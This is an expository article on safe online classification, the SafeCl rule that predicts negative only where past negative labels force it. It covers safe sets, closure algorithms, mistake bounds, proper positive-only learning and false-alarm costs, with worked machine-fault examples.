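# Safe online classification: predicting negative only where past negative labels force it

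## Online classification and its two kinds of error

Safe online classification is a machine learning technique that sorts inputs into positive and negative one at a time, as they arrive, and under stated assumptions never calls a positive input negative. Syed, Slivkins and Mishra (2010), in *Adapting to the Shifting Intent of Search Queries*, set out the rule behind it, which they named SafeCl. The rule is to predict negative only when the negative labels received so far leave no other possibility, and to predict positive otherwise. This produces some false alarms, which are negative inputs predicted positive. In ordinary online classification, the learner instead tries to make few mistakes of either kind.

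### The game, round by round

In batch learning, the more familiar setting, a learner studies a set of labelled examples, settles on a classifier and then applies it to new inputs. An online learner has no training period and must predict on the very first input. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, described each round in three steps:

1. An input arrives.
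2. The learner predicts +1 (positive) or −1 (negative).
3. The learner finds out the correct label.

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies "apple tasting", a version of the game in which the third step, revealing the label, happens only after a positive prediction.

The theory makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. An adversary who knows the learner's algorithm may choose the inputs and their order to do the most damage. The adversary may also put off deciding on the correct answers, as long as a single rule fits all of them in the end. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) note in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive* that waiting gains nothing against a deterministic learner, because the adversary can work out all of the learner's predictions and fix the answers beforehand.

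Few real data streams are chosen by an adversary, but a guarantee that holds against one also holds when a machine wears out or the seasons change, without any need to model those changes. A limit on the total number of mistakes does not limit how late they can occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one easy input for as long as it likes before turning to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle.

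### A machine with an unknown threshold

A concept is a function that labels every possible input +1 or −1. The true concept gives the correct labels. The learner is not given the true concept, but it starts with a set of candidates called the concept class, written F.

Suppose a machine is faulty whenever its temperature exceeds some threshold. The operator knows only that the threshold is a whole number of degrees from 60 to 75. The inputs are temperature readings, also in whole degrees. Each possible threshold gives one concept, so F contains 16 concepts. If the threshold is 70, for example, readings of 71 and above get +1, and readings of 70 and below get −1. Industry uses such rules. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the example of systems that check aircraft landing gear against fault thresholds.

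A positive prediction raises the alarm. A false positive is a positive prediction on an input whose true label is negative, so the alarm sounds even though the machine is fine. A false negative, or miss, is a negative prediction on an input whose true label is positive, so the machine is faulty but no alarm sounds.

A problem is realizable if the true concept belongs to F. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, observe that without some such restriction the adversary could answer the opposite of every prediction, and no learner could prevent this. They describe realizability as a promise that the labels will always fit some concept in a class the learner knows. The promise fails if the machine's real threshold is 78, or if the machine also breaks down in the cold. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, call the assumption "rather strong" and suspect that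 it partly explains why researchers paid Littlestone's theory relatively little attention.

The version space is the set of concepts in F that agree with every label received so far. Suppose the machine was fine at 66 degrees and faulty at 72. The threshold must then lie between 66 and 71, which leaves six of the 16 concepts. All six classify a reading of 80 as faulty and a reading of 60 as fine, but they disagree about 69. If the problem is realizable and the labels are correct, the version space always contains the true concept, even if it shrinks to a single concept.

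### The halving algorithm

A learner could pick any concept in the version space and predict the label it gives. Each mistake then eliminates at least that concept, so the learner makes at most |F| − 1 mistakes, or 15 for the machine. The halving algorithm does much better by predicting the label that the majority of concepts in the version space give the new input.

Its mistake bound holds because each mistake at least halves the version space. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the surviving concepts were wrong, and they all drop out. The true concept never drops out, so at least one concept always remains, and a set of |F| concepts allows at most log₂|F| mistakes. That is at most four mistakes for 16 thresholds and nine for a thousand, however long the game lasts.

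Storing every surviving concept is infeasible for most large classes, but it is unnecessary for thresholds. Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, write the algorithm for thresholds as a binary search that stores only the two ends of the range still in doubt. A false positive moves one end, and a false negative moves the other.

Here is the halving algorithm on the machine, with a true threshold of 65 and ties going to negative, as in Littlestone's version:

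| Round | Reading | Thresholds still possible | Votes for fault / no fault | Prediction | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 60–75 | 6 / 10 | −1 | +1 | miss |
| 2 | 64 | 60–65 | 4 / 2 | +1 | −1 | false positive |
| 3 | 65 | 64–65 | 1 / 1 | −1 | −1 | correct |

After three rounds only the threshold of 65 is left, so the learner will make no more mistakes. It has made one mistake of each kind, but the algorithm does not control that split. If the true threshold is 60 and the readings are 68, 64, 62 and 61, every vote is a tie, so every prediction is negative and all four mistakes are misses. If the threshold is 75 and the readings are 69, 73 and 75, the same algorithm makes three false alarms and no misses. The bound of four limits the total number of mistakes, whatever their kind.

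One of Littlestone's examples shows this more clearly, though he used it to show that log₂|F| can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that exactly one of a machine's 2ⁿ possible states is faulty, and the learner does not know which. There are 2ⁿ concepts, so the bound is n mistakes, but the halving algorithm makes at most one. For any given state, only one concept predicts a fault, so the algorithm predicts negative and is wrong only when the faulty state appears. By the usual count this learner is close to perfect, but its one mistake is to miss the fault the first time it occurs.

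Recent work still counts mistakes this way. Daga and Ramu study alarms that should go off when a reading falls within a band whose lower and upper ends are unknown. The natural learner predicts negative until it sees its first positive example, then runs a binary search for each end. With seven possible readings, an adversary can force it to make five mistakes, while the best possible learner makes at most four, and Daga and Ramu fault it for the extra one. But its first mistake is always a miss, which may be a more serious problem than the extra mistake for someone running an alarm.

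### Two measures of a concept class

With 16 thresholds, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than four mistakes. An adversary can present a reading of 68, which splits the thresholds eight and eight, and declare the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is. The adversary then repeats this with the remaining eight thresholds, then four, then two. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee in a realizable problem when an adversary picks the inputs. Equivalently, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of positive and negative answers fits some concept in the class. For c thresholds, it equals log₂ c, rounded down.

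The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the concepts in a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1. A reading of 68 is faulty under some thresholds and fine under others, but no threshold makes a lower reading faulty and a higher one fine, so no pair of readings can take all four combinations of labels.

The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which in turn never exceeds log₂|F|. The gaps can be very large. If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the VC dimension is still 1, and a learner that sees random samples learns easily. But the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as Sutherland and Hu show, because the adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the range still in doubt and contradicting the learner forever.

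Halving can make more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. Littlestone constructs a class of nine concepts on which halving can make three mistakes, while an optimal algorithm makes at most two. His standard optimal algorithm avoids the extra mistake by predicting the label whose supporting concepts have the larger Littlestone dimension, rather than the label with more supporting concepts. This algorithm is mostly of theoretical interest, since Attias and colleagues report that even approximating the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor is computationally intractable. Like halving, it does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

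### When one error costs more than the other

Treating the two kinds of error alike makes sense if they do equal harm, but often they do not. The contest built on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *APS Failure at Scania Trucks* (2016) involved identifying heavy trucks with a failing component in the air pressure system, which the brakes depend on. An unnecessary check by a mechanic cost 10, and a missed faulty truck cost 500. The winning entry raised 542 false alarms and missed 9 faulty trucks, for a total cost of 9,920. The third-place entry made fewer errors, 413 against the winner's 551, but 15 of them were misses, so its total cost was 11,480.

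At those prices, the halving algorithm's four misses on the temperature example cost 2,000, and its three false alarms cost 30. A mistake bound of four is of little use to an operator who cannot tell which of these costs to expect.

Some learners control which kind of mistake they make. The lecture slides *Machine Learning Theory*, based on notes by the computer scientist Avrim Blum, contain a simple example, which can be described as an alarm for a machine with n warning lights. Some of the lights are meaningful, and the machine is faulty exactly when at least one of those is on. The learner starts by treating every light as meaningful, and it raises the alarm whenever any light it still treats as meaningful is on. A false alarm shows that none of the lights then on is meaningful, so the learner ignores them afterwards. It never discards a meaningful light, so it never misses a fault. Each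 false alarm removes at least one light, so there are at most n false alarms.

There are 2ⁿ possible sets of meaningful lights, so the halving algorithm also has a bound of n mistakes. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer, because an adversary can switch on one light at a time and contradict each prediction. Avoiding all misses therefore does not increase the worst-case number of mistakes for this class, but it can for other classes. In the example with one faulty state among 2ⁿ, halving made one mistake. A learner that refuses to risk a miss has to raise the alarm at every state it has not yet seen to be healthy, so an adversary can force 2ⁿ − 1 false alarms before the faulty state comes up.

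Which of the two errors a learner should rule out depends on the application. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, one of the founding works of learning theory, required a hypothesis with no false positives but allowed it to miss a small fraction of the positives. They argue that such a one-sided guarantee matters where false positives do much more harm than misses, and they mention systems that generate text, where a false positive is an invalid output that the system treats as valid. Swapping the two labels turns Valiant's ban on false positives into the ban on misses studied here.

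Syed and colleagues considered false negatives the more serious error, and their use of the word "safe" reflects that. A classifier is safe for a concept class if, given only correct labels, it never outputs a false negative on a realizable problem. A classifier that is safe in this sense may still do harm through false positives. One that labels every input positive is safe but useless, so a safe classifier is worth having only if it also limits the number of false positives.

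## The safe set and the prediction rule

A safe classifier may predict negative only on inputs that cannot be positive, so it needs a way to tell which inputs those are. Let N be the set of inputs that have received a negative label so far. The safe set, written S_F(N), is

S_F(N) = { x : no concept f in F has f(x) = +1 and f(x′) = −1 for every x′ in N }.

An input is in the safe set if no concept labels it positive while labelling everything in N negative. "Safe" refers to predicting negative on that input.

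The machine's unknown threshold is a whole number from 60 to 75 degrees. If the machine was fine at 66 degrees, the threshold must be at least 66, so the safe set contains every reading up to 66. It does not contain 67, because a threshold of 66 would make 67 a fault. Before any label arrives, the safe set already contains the readings up to 60, which are fine under all 16 thresholds.

### SafeCl step by step

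SafeCl predicts negative exactly on the safe set. As an algorithm, it works like this:

1. Start with N empty.
2. When an input x arrives, look for a concept in F that labels x positive and every input in N negative.
3. If there is one, predict +1. If there is none, predict −1.
4. If the prediction was +1 and the true label turns out to be −1, add x to N. Otherwise, leave N alone.

The algorithm stores only N. It does not use positive labels, and in the search system Syed and colleagues designed it for, it never receives any, because it gets a label only after a false positive.

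Unlike the halving algorithm, SafeCl predicts positive if even one concept classifies the input as positive. Halving missed the fault at 66 degrees because only six of the 16 concepts classified that reading as positive. SafeCl would have raised the alarm even if only one had.

Let F_N be the set of concepts in F that label all of N negative. An input lies outside the safe set exactly when at least one concept in F_N labels it positive, so SafeCl predicts positive on the union of these concepts' positive regions. After the machine was fine at 66 degrees, F_N contains the thresholds from 66 to 75. Their positive regions are the readings above 66, above 67 and so on, and the union is the readings above 66.

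If no concept fits the labels, F_N is empty, so the union is also empty and SafeCl predicts negative everywhere. This cannot happen while the labels are correct and the problem is realizable.

Every concept that could still be true labels the inputs in the safe set negative, so a positive prediction there would certainly be a false alarm. The rule avoids these false alarms by predicting negative on these inputs. Without this half of the rule, the classifier would predict positive on every input.

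A safe classifier that has only the negative labels in N must predict positive everywhere outside the safe set. By definition, for any x outside that set, some concept f labels N negative and x positive. If f is the true concept, a classifier that predicts negative on x misses a positive, and the labels in N could not have ruled this out. SafeCl predicts positive only outside the safe set, so no safe classifier with the same labels raises fewer alarms.

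### Three properties of the safe set

The safe set has three properties that follow directly from its definition.

The safe set contains N, because a concept that labels all of N negative cannot label any point in N positive.

S_F(N) grows with N. Suppose N is part of a larger set M, and x is in S_F(N). A concept that labels all of M negative also labels all of N negative, so it cannot label x positive, and so x is in S_F(M).

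*Adding members of the safe set to N does not change the safe set.* Let A be any collection of inputs from S_F(N). By the previous property, S_F(N ∪ A) contains S_F(N). To show that the two sets are equal, take any x outside S_F(N). Some concept f labels N negative and x positive. Since A lies in S_F(N), f also labels every member of A negative. Thus f labels all of N ∪ A negative and x positive, so x is also outside S_F(N ∪ A).

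Mathematicians call an operation with these properties a closure operator. A familiar example maps a set of points to its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

Because the safe set contains N, SafeCl never raises a false alarm twice on the same input. The safe set also never shrinks, so SafeCl keeps predicting negative on any input it has once called negative. Adding members of the safe set to N does not enlarge the safe set, so a label that arrived after a negative prediction would be useless, and step 4 can ignore it.

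In the last proof, the step from "f cannot label it positive" to "f labels it negative" requires every concept to label every input. Syed and colleagues also use concepts with a margin, a gap around the boundary in which no input occurs. The third property can then fail, because an input that occurs cannot lie in the true concept's gap, so its appearance alone gives information about where the boundary is.

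### A run with two features

Suppose the machine has a pressure gauge as well as a thermometer. The machine is fine exactly when its temperature lies in one normal range and its pressure in another, and the operator knows neither range. The two ranges form a box, and each possible box gives a concept that labels points inside it negative and points outside it positive. Syed and colleagues considered such classes well suited to detecting events that affect a search query, since a large change in some statistic, such as the query's volume, typically precedes such an event.

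For this class, the safe set is the smallest box that contains N. Any box that contains N also contains the smallest one, so every concept that labels N negative labels the whole smallest box negative. No point outside it is safe, because the smallest box could itself be the true negative region. When N is empty, the safe set is empty too, because every input lies outside some box.

Let the true normal ranges be 60 to 70 degrees and 3 to 6 bar, with all readings in whole numbers.

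| Round | Input | Prediction | True label | Result | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64°, 4 bar | +1 | −1 | false positive | 64°, 4 bar only |
| 2 | 68°, 5 bar | +1 | −1 | false positive | 64–68°, 4–5 bar |
| 3 | 66°, 4 bar | −1 | −1 | correct | 64–68°, 4–5 bar |
| 4 | 74°, 5 bar | +1 | +1 | correct | 64–68°, 4–5 bar |
| 5 | 62°, 6 bar | +1 | −1 | false positive | 62–68°, 4–6 bar |
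| 6 | 67°, 6 bar | −1 | −1 | correct | 62–68°, 4–6 bar |

The input in round 3 is new, but any box that contains the first two inputs also contains it. From the real fault in round 4, an observer can infer that the temperature range must end below 74, because 5 bar is a normal pressure. But the smallest box is still possible, so the safe set does not change.

Round 6 shows how much the rule relies on its concept class. The machine had never been at 67 degrees and 6 bar. SafeCl predicts that this is normal because the machine was normal at 62 degrees and 6 bar, and at 68 degrees and 5 bar. This reasoning is valid if the normal region is a box, but the prediction could be a miss if the machine can tolerate high pressure only when it is cool.

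After six inputs and three false alarms, the safe set covers 21 of the 44 normal combinations. Two false alarms at opposite corners of the true box, one at 60 degrees and 3 bar and the other at 70 degrees and 6 bar, would have been enough for the safe set to cover all 44.

### The closure algorithm

A rule of the same form already existed for the opposite label. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, call it the Closure algorithm and trace it to a 1987 paper by B. K. Natarajan. It predicts positive only where past positive examples force it, meaning that every concept that labels all those examples positive also labels the new input positive. The set of such inputs is called the closure of the examples. If the positive region is an unknown box, the closure is the smallest box around the positive examples.

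Swapping the labels turns one rule into the other. If we replace every concept in F with its opposite, which swaps positive and negative, the concepts that labelled all of N negative now label all of N positive. The inputs they all labelled negative are now the inputs they all label positive, so the safe set of N in the original class is the closure of N in the swapped class.

| | SafeCl | Closure algorithm |
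|---|---|---|
| Labels it uses | negative | positive |
| Label it gives only when certain | negative | positive |
| Errors it can make | false positives | false negatives |
| Classes that always contain its prediction | union-closed | intersection-closed |

The last row uses the terms intersection-closed and union-closed. A class is intersection-closed if, whenever a finite set of inputs fits inside some concept's positive region, the closure of that set is the positive region of a concept in the class. A class is union-closed if, whenever some concept labels a finite set N negative, the union of the positive regions of all such concepts is the positive region of a concept in the class. When N is the set of past negatives, this union is where SafeCl predicts positive. Helmbold and colleagues point out that a class is intersection-closed exactly when the class of its complements is union-closed.

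*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) lists boxes among the intersection-closed classes, along with conjunctions ("positive if all of these conditions hold") and the concepts that label at most d inputs positive. Swapping the labels in a conjunction gives an "or" rule. The learner for the machine with n warning lights ignored every light that had been on during a false alarm. This was SafeCl applied to "or" rules, because the union of all the "or" rules that fit the negatives is the rule that treats every remaining light as meaningful.

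Results about the closure algorithm carry over to SafeCl in the same way. Helmbold and colleagues consider an adversary who picks t inputs, which are then presented in random order. They show that for an intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, the closure algorithm errs on the last input with probability at most d/t.

The machine with two gauges, where the VC dimension is 4, illustrates the argument. The last of the t inputs can cause a false alarm only if the smallest box around all the normal inputs would shrink without it, which means it is the only normal input touching one of the sides. A box has four sides, so at most four inputs are like this, and the chance that one of them comes last is at most 4/t. Summed over the first 1,000 inputs, this gives an expected number of false alarms of at most about 30.

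The same reasoning limits how many examples SafeCl has to store. Four negatives, one touching each side, are enough to reproduce the box, so the algorithm can discard the rest. Helmbold and colleagues prove more generally that for an intersection-closed class, d well-chosen examples always have the same closure as the full set.

In batch learning, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* proves that the closure algorithm achieves the best possible error bound, up to a constant factor, for every intersection-closed class, even though it uses labels of only one kind.

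### When the prediction is not itself a concept

In the example with two gauges, SafeCl's prediction after the first label is always a concept in the class, of the form "faulty outside this box". That is not true of every class. In Daga and Ramu's problem of the unknown band, readings run from 1 to 7. If reading 4 turns out to be negative, every band still possible lies within 1–3 or within 5–7. The union of these bands is 1–3 together with 5–7, so SafeCl raises the alarm on both sides of 4, which no single band does.

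The prediction falls outside the class because it combines concepts that cannot all be true. Each reading in 1–3 could be faulty, and so could each reading in 5–7, but they cannot be faulty together. SafeCl classifies each input separately, so its predictions need not fit one consistent account of where the faults are.

A learner is proper if its predictions always come from a concept in the class, and improper otherwise. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) describes the closure algorithm as proper for intersection-closed classes. For any other class the algorithm is improper, because it works in a larger class that also contains the missing intersections.

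The larger class can be much harder to learn. In the example where exactly one of 2ⁿ states is faulty, the original class has VC dimension 1. Its unions include every non-empty set of states, which raises the VC dimension to 2ⁿ − 1.

This example also shows that ignoring positive labels can cause unnecessary false alarms. Once the faulty state has appeared, an observer knows that all the others are healthy. SafeCl does not use that label, so it can go on raising false alarms. A variant that searched only the version space, which takes positive labels into account, would stop raising them at once and would still be safe.

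For a union-closed class, the variant would not improve on SafeCl. SafeCl's predictions then form a concept in the class that agrees with every negative label. This concept also agrees with every positive label, because SafeCl never misses a positive. It therefore always stays in the version space, so the variant would raise every alarm that SafeCl raises.

### If the learner must choose from the class

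An online learner only has to output a label in each round, so its labels don't need to fit a single concept. But an operator may need to program the alarm with one band. After the negative label at 4, the only band that covers every possible fault is 1–7, which will repeat the known false alarm at 4. Any narrower band risks a miss. The problem is worse in the example with one faulty state, because every concept in the class covers a single state and so risks missing a fault elsewhere.

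Requiring the learner to output a concept from the class, called proper learning, can make learning impossible. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions such as loan approvals, where people who expect a refusal may change their situation slightly to get approved. False positives are especially harmful here because they encourage changes that earn approval without making people good borrowers. The closure algorithm makes no false positives, and it learns every intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension in this setting. The paper also considers a finite set of inputs, one of which every concept labels negative. It shows that if the class is not intersection-closed on the remaining inputs, every proper learner fails under some distribution and some set of possible changes.

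Two papers from 2026 are about what a proper learner can do in a more standard setting. The learner receives only random positive examples and must return a concept from the class. Small amounts of both false-positive and false-negative error are acceptable. Natarajan had shown that a proper learner that must avoid all false positives can succeed only if the class is intersection-closed. He conjectured that this remains true if the learner may make a few false positives.

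Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, refute the conjecture with a simple class. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 upwards. One concept labels only 1 positive, another labels only 2 positive, and each of the rest labels 1, 2 and one other number positive. Suppose the sample contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else. The closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class, so the learner must add a third number without knowing which is right. If it always adds the same one, an adversary can make that number negative and very common.

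Their learner avoids this by drawing the third number at random from k candidates. It then includes any particular negative number with probability at most 1/k, so the expected rate of false positives is also at most 1/k, and k can be arbitrarily large. Leaving out the correct third number adds little error, because if that number were common, it would probably have appeared in the sample.

For this class the learner can be deterministic. It can use the number of 1s in the sample as its third number, since that count varies unpredictably from sample to sample. This method fails for the class whose concepts each label 1 and one other number positive, although a randomized learner still succeeds there. The sample may consist entirely of 1s, in which case a deterministic learner gives the same answer every time and an adversary can exploit it.

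Randomness does not always help, however. If the only concepts are {0, 1} and {0, 2}, a proper learner that has seen only 0s must label either 1 or 2 positive. It chooses one of them at least half the time, and an adversary can make that one negative and common. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a randomized proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and the learner can always spread its risk. This second condition means that every sample has a list of concepts that fit it, with a length that does not depend on the sample, and that only a small fraction of them label any given input outside the closure positive.

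Swapping the labels turns the false positives in these results into misses. A proper learner of this kind can keep misses rare, but it does not guarantee that there will be none, and that guarantee is the reason for using SafeCl.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class of VC dimension two for which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner exists, assuming the axioms are consistent. The same axioms do prove that a randomized proper learner exists for this class.

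The class is built from a very large infinite set A and an infinite list of extra inputs called markers. Each concept labels as positive either a single input or all of A plus one marker. Once the sample contains two different members of A, the closure is A itself, which is not in the class, so to cover A, a learner must add a marker. To stay unpredictable, it must vary the marker from sample to sample. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, it can do this. If A is large enough, then for any deterministic rule, A has an infinite subset where the rule behaves the same way on all samples of distinct inputs, and an adversary can draw the samples from that subset. The axioms do not determine which case applies to the paper's A.

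Such cases occur only on very large sets of inputs. On any countable set, including the set of all finite strings a computer can store, a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class meets both conditions for a randomized proper learner and also contains the closure of each individual input that can be positive.

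## Why the rule never misses a positive

SafeCl never predicts negative on a positive input if the negative labels it receives are correct and the true concept f* belongs to F. Syed and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Let N be the negatives received so far, and suppose SafeCl predicts −1 on some input x whose true label is +1.

1. f* labels x positive, because f* gives the correct labels.
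2. f* labels every input in N negative. *This step needs the negative labels to be correct.*
3. f* belongs to F. *This step needs the problem to be realizable.*
4. So F contains a concept that labels x positive and all of N negative.
5. SafeCl predicts −1 only if F contains no such concept, so it cannot have predicted −1 on x.

Suppose the machine's true threshold is 70 degrees and a reading of 72 arrives. SafeCl searches for a threshold that makes 72 a fault and fits the negative labels. The search must succeed, because 70 meets both conditions.

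The argument applies to each round separately and uses only the labels received before that round. If SafeCl misses a positive, either an earlier label was wrong or the true concept lies outside F.

### What the proof does not need

No step mentions a probability distribution. An adversary can study N and then choose any x, and the proof still holds.

Guarantees that rely on a distribution are usually weaker, but some apply where SafeCl's does not. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) defines "negative reliable learning", in which a learner trained on random examples must, with high probability, output a classifier with almost no false negatives. This definition allows a few missed positives, but it also allows data that no concept in the class fits perfectly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) uses "safe online classification" for a different problem, in which a learner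 decides which patients to test for a disease. Patients arrive at random, and each is ill with a probability that depends on the patient's features. One patient can be ill and another healthy even if their features are identical, so past results generally cannot make a negative prediction certain.

A distribution over inputs helps limit how often a cautious learner must fall back on its safe response. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a mix of random inputs and inputs chosen by an adversary. One of its learners predicts only when every concept in the version space agrees, and otherwise abstains. It never makes a wrong prediction, whatever the adversary inserts. The distribution is used only to limit abstentions. For a threshold between 0 and 1, the number of abstentions on random inputs grows with the logarithm of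 the number of rounds.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) describes Natarajan's theorem for proper learners that must avoid all false positives, and this theorem has the same two parts. Such a learner outputs the consistent concept whose positive region lies inside that of every other consistent concept. This rules out false positives under any distribution, and a finite VC dimension keeps false negatives rare.

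The proof also works when F is infinite. If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the halving algorithm's bound of log₂|F| is infinite, but SafeCl still never misses a positive. However, an adversary can force false alarms indefinitely, with healthy readings of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. If F contains every possible concept, a label gives no information about any other input, so the safe set is N itself and SafeCl raises the alarm on every input except those already labeled negative.

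The proof uses no positive labels, and N can be any collection of correctly labelled negatives. If some labels never arrive, the safe set is smaller and SafeCl predicts positive more often, but step 2 still holds for the labels that did arrive. Even an adversary who chooses which labels to withhold cannot cause a miss by withholding them.

The proof also covers concepts with a margin, even though one of the three properties of the safe set can fail for them. The proof only requires the true concept to label x and the members of N, which it does because no input that occurs lies in its gap.

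### The least cautious safe rule

No safe rule that uses only negative labels can be less cautious than SafeCl, because any input outside the safe set could still be positive given those labels. A full proof must also show that an adversary can make a less cautious rule miss a positive.

Suppose another deterministic rule uses only the negative labels it has received. After receiving negative labels for a set N, it predicts negative on an input x outside S_F(N). By definition, F contains a concept f that labels x positive and all of N negative. The adversary makes f the true concept and starts again, presenting only the inputs in N, in the order in which the rule received their labels, and then x. The rule receives the same negative labels as before, so it again predicts negative on x, which is now positive.

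*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) contains a proof of this kind for automated planning, with the labels reversed. Its learner allows an action only within the convex hull of the states where the action has worked in past runs. Suppose another learner also allows the action in a state beyond one face of the hull. Every past success lies on the near side of that face, so the action may be impossible on the far side, which makes the more permissive learner unsafe.

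The comparison also holds over a whole run, provided that every concept labels every input and every false alarm reveals the input's label. Let Z be the set of all negative inputs that have appeared so far, and take any safe rule that uses only negative labels. If a member of Z was outside the safe set of the labels received by then, the rule had to predict positive, so it received the label. The other members of Z were already in the safe set when they appeared, so adding them to the labelled negatives does not change the safe set, which is therefore S_F(Z).

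This is true of SafeCl and of every competing rule, so in each round they all have the same safe set. They must all predict positive outside it, and SafeCl predicts positive nowhere else. SafeCl therefore raises a false alarm only in rounds where every competing rule does too.

### What positive labels add

The variant of SafeCl that also uses positive labels can be called the *version-space rule*. It predicts negative only when every concept in the version space labels the example negative. The true concept is in the version space, so the rule never misses a positive. The only added requirement is that the positive labels are also correct.

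El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a batch version in which the classifier rejects an input if the consistent concepts disagree about it. Treating each rejection as an alarm gives the version-space rule. They prove, by an argument like the one for SafeCl, that any classifier guaranteed to be right whenever it predicts must reject at least as many inputs. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, use the version-space rule in an online game where the learner sees the true label after every positive prediction.

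The difference from SafeCl is largest when exactly one of a machine's n states is faulty. Here is a run with five states, in which C is the faulty one:

| Round | State | True label | SafeCl | Version-space rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | A | −1 | +1, false alarm | −1 |
| 3 | B | −1 | +1, false alarm | −1 |
| 4 | D | −1 | +1, false alarm | −1 |
| 5 | E | −1 | +1, false alarm | −1 |

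After round 1, only one concept fits the positive label, so the version-space rule raises no more false alarms. SafeCl still has no negative labels. When A arrives, the concept "only A is faulty" fits everything in N, so SafeCl raises the alarm. The negative label for A eliminates only that concept, so the same thing happens with B, D and E. With n states, SafeCl can raise n − 1 false alarms after the fault has appeared.

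The benefit depends on the order of the inputs. If the faulty state comes last, both rules raise n − 1 false alarms. If each state appears once, in random order, the version-space rule raises (n − 1)/2 false alarms on average, and SafeCl still raises n − 1.

For any class, using positive labels does not reduce the worst-case number of false alarms. If we take a run in which SafeCl raises as many false alarms as an adversary can force, and delete the rounds without false alarms, SafeCl still raises all of them because its predictions depend only on its earlier false alarms. All the remaining labels are negative, so the version space is the set of concepts that label N negative, and the version-space rule makes the same predictions as SafeCl.

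Whether positive labels can help depends on the structure of the class. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) store a version space by its boundaries. The upper boundary holds the most optimistic hypotheses, here the consistent concepts with the largest positive regions. For a finite class, the version-space rule predicts positive wherever at least one concept on this boundary does. A positive label on an input removes the boundary concepts that label it negative.

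The two rules behave identically on a finite union-closed class. The boundary then always contains a single concept, and no positive label can remove it. When exactly one state is faulty, every candidate starts on the boundary, and the first positive label removes all but one of them.

In a less extreme example, a machine is faulty on hot days, on humid days, or only on days that are both, and the operator does not know which. The boundary contains "faulty when hot" and "faulty when humid". If the machine fails on a cool, humid day, only "faulty when humid" fits. The version-space rule then predicts no fault on a hot, dry day, but SafeCl raises a false alarm.

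Using positive labels also makes the rule depend more on F containing the true concept. If two states are faulty instead of one, the version-space rule predicts negative everywhere else after finding the first, so it misses the second. SafeCl catches both, because when the second faulty state arrives, the concept "only this state is faulty" is still consistent with the past negative labels. More generally, SafeCl stays safe if the true positive region is a union of positive regions of concepts in F, even if F does not contain that union.

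### Silence after an alarm

In the game that Syed and colleagues define, the learner receives a label exactly when its positive prediction is wrong. If no label follows a positive prediction, the prediction must have been correct. A learner could treat the missing label as a positive label and apply the version-space rule, but SafeCl does not use this information.

SafeCl has good reason to ignore missing labels in the search system, where they are less reliable than in the game. The system can fail to label a false alarm if what searchers want changes shortly before or after it. A learner that treated the missing label as positive could eliminate the true concept and later miss a positive. With SafeCl, a missing label can only lead to more false alarms.

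### The cost of ruling out every miss

Both rules are optimal only among rules that never miss, and certainty can be expensive. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that after m random examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, their classifier rejects a new input with probability at most

(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

An ordinary learner always predicts and is sometimes wrong. The standard bound on its error has ln|F| where the certain classifier's rejection bound has |F| ln 2. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the certain classifier may reject about 7% of inputs, while the ordinary learner errs on at most about 0.1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that linear dependence on |F| is sometimes unavoidable, using a class of concepts that each have one positive input, where each negative example eliminates at most one concept.

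For infinite classes, the classifier can reject new inputs with probability 1, however many examples it has seen. This happens, for example, with a certain distribution on two facing arcs separated by an unknown straight line.

Goel and colleagues similarly criticize learners that abstain whenever they are uncertain. Suppose faults occur in two separate bands of readings, and readings from the second band are very rare. Until one appears, the second band could lie between almost any two healthy readings, so a learner that predicts only when certain has to keep abstaining.

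One proposed learner predicts negative between two neighbouring healthy readings, predicts positive between two neighbouring faulty ones, and abstains elsewhere. With d bands, it makes at most d wrong predictions, because each error reveals two new band edges and there are only 2d. Some of these errors can be misses, because the learner predicts negative if the first reading from the second band falls between two healthy readings.

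## How many false positives the rule can make

Syed and colleagues measure a classifier's false positives by its FP-complexity, the largest number an adversary can force it to make. The adversary may choose any concept in F as the true one and present any sequence of inputs, however long. The classifier receives a label only after a false positive.

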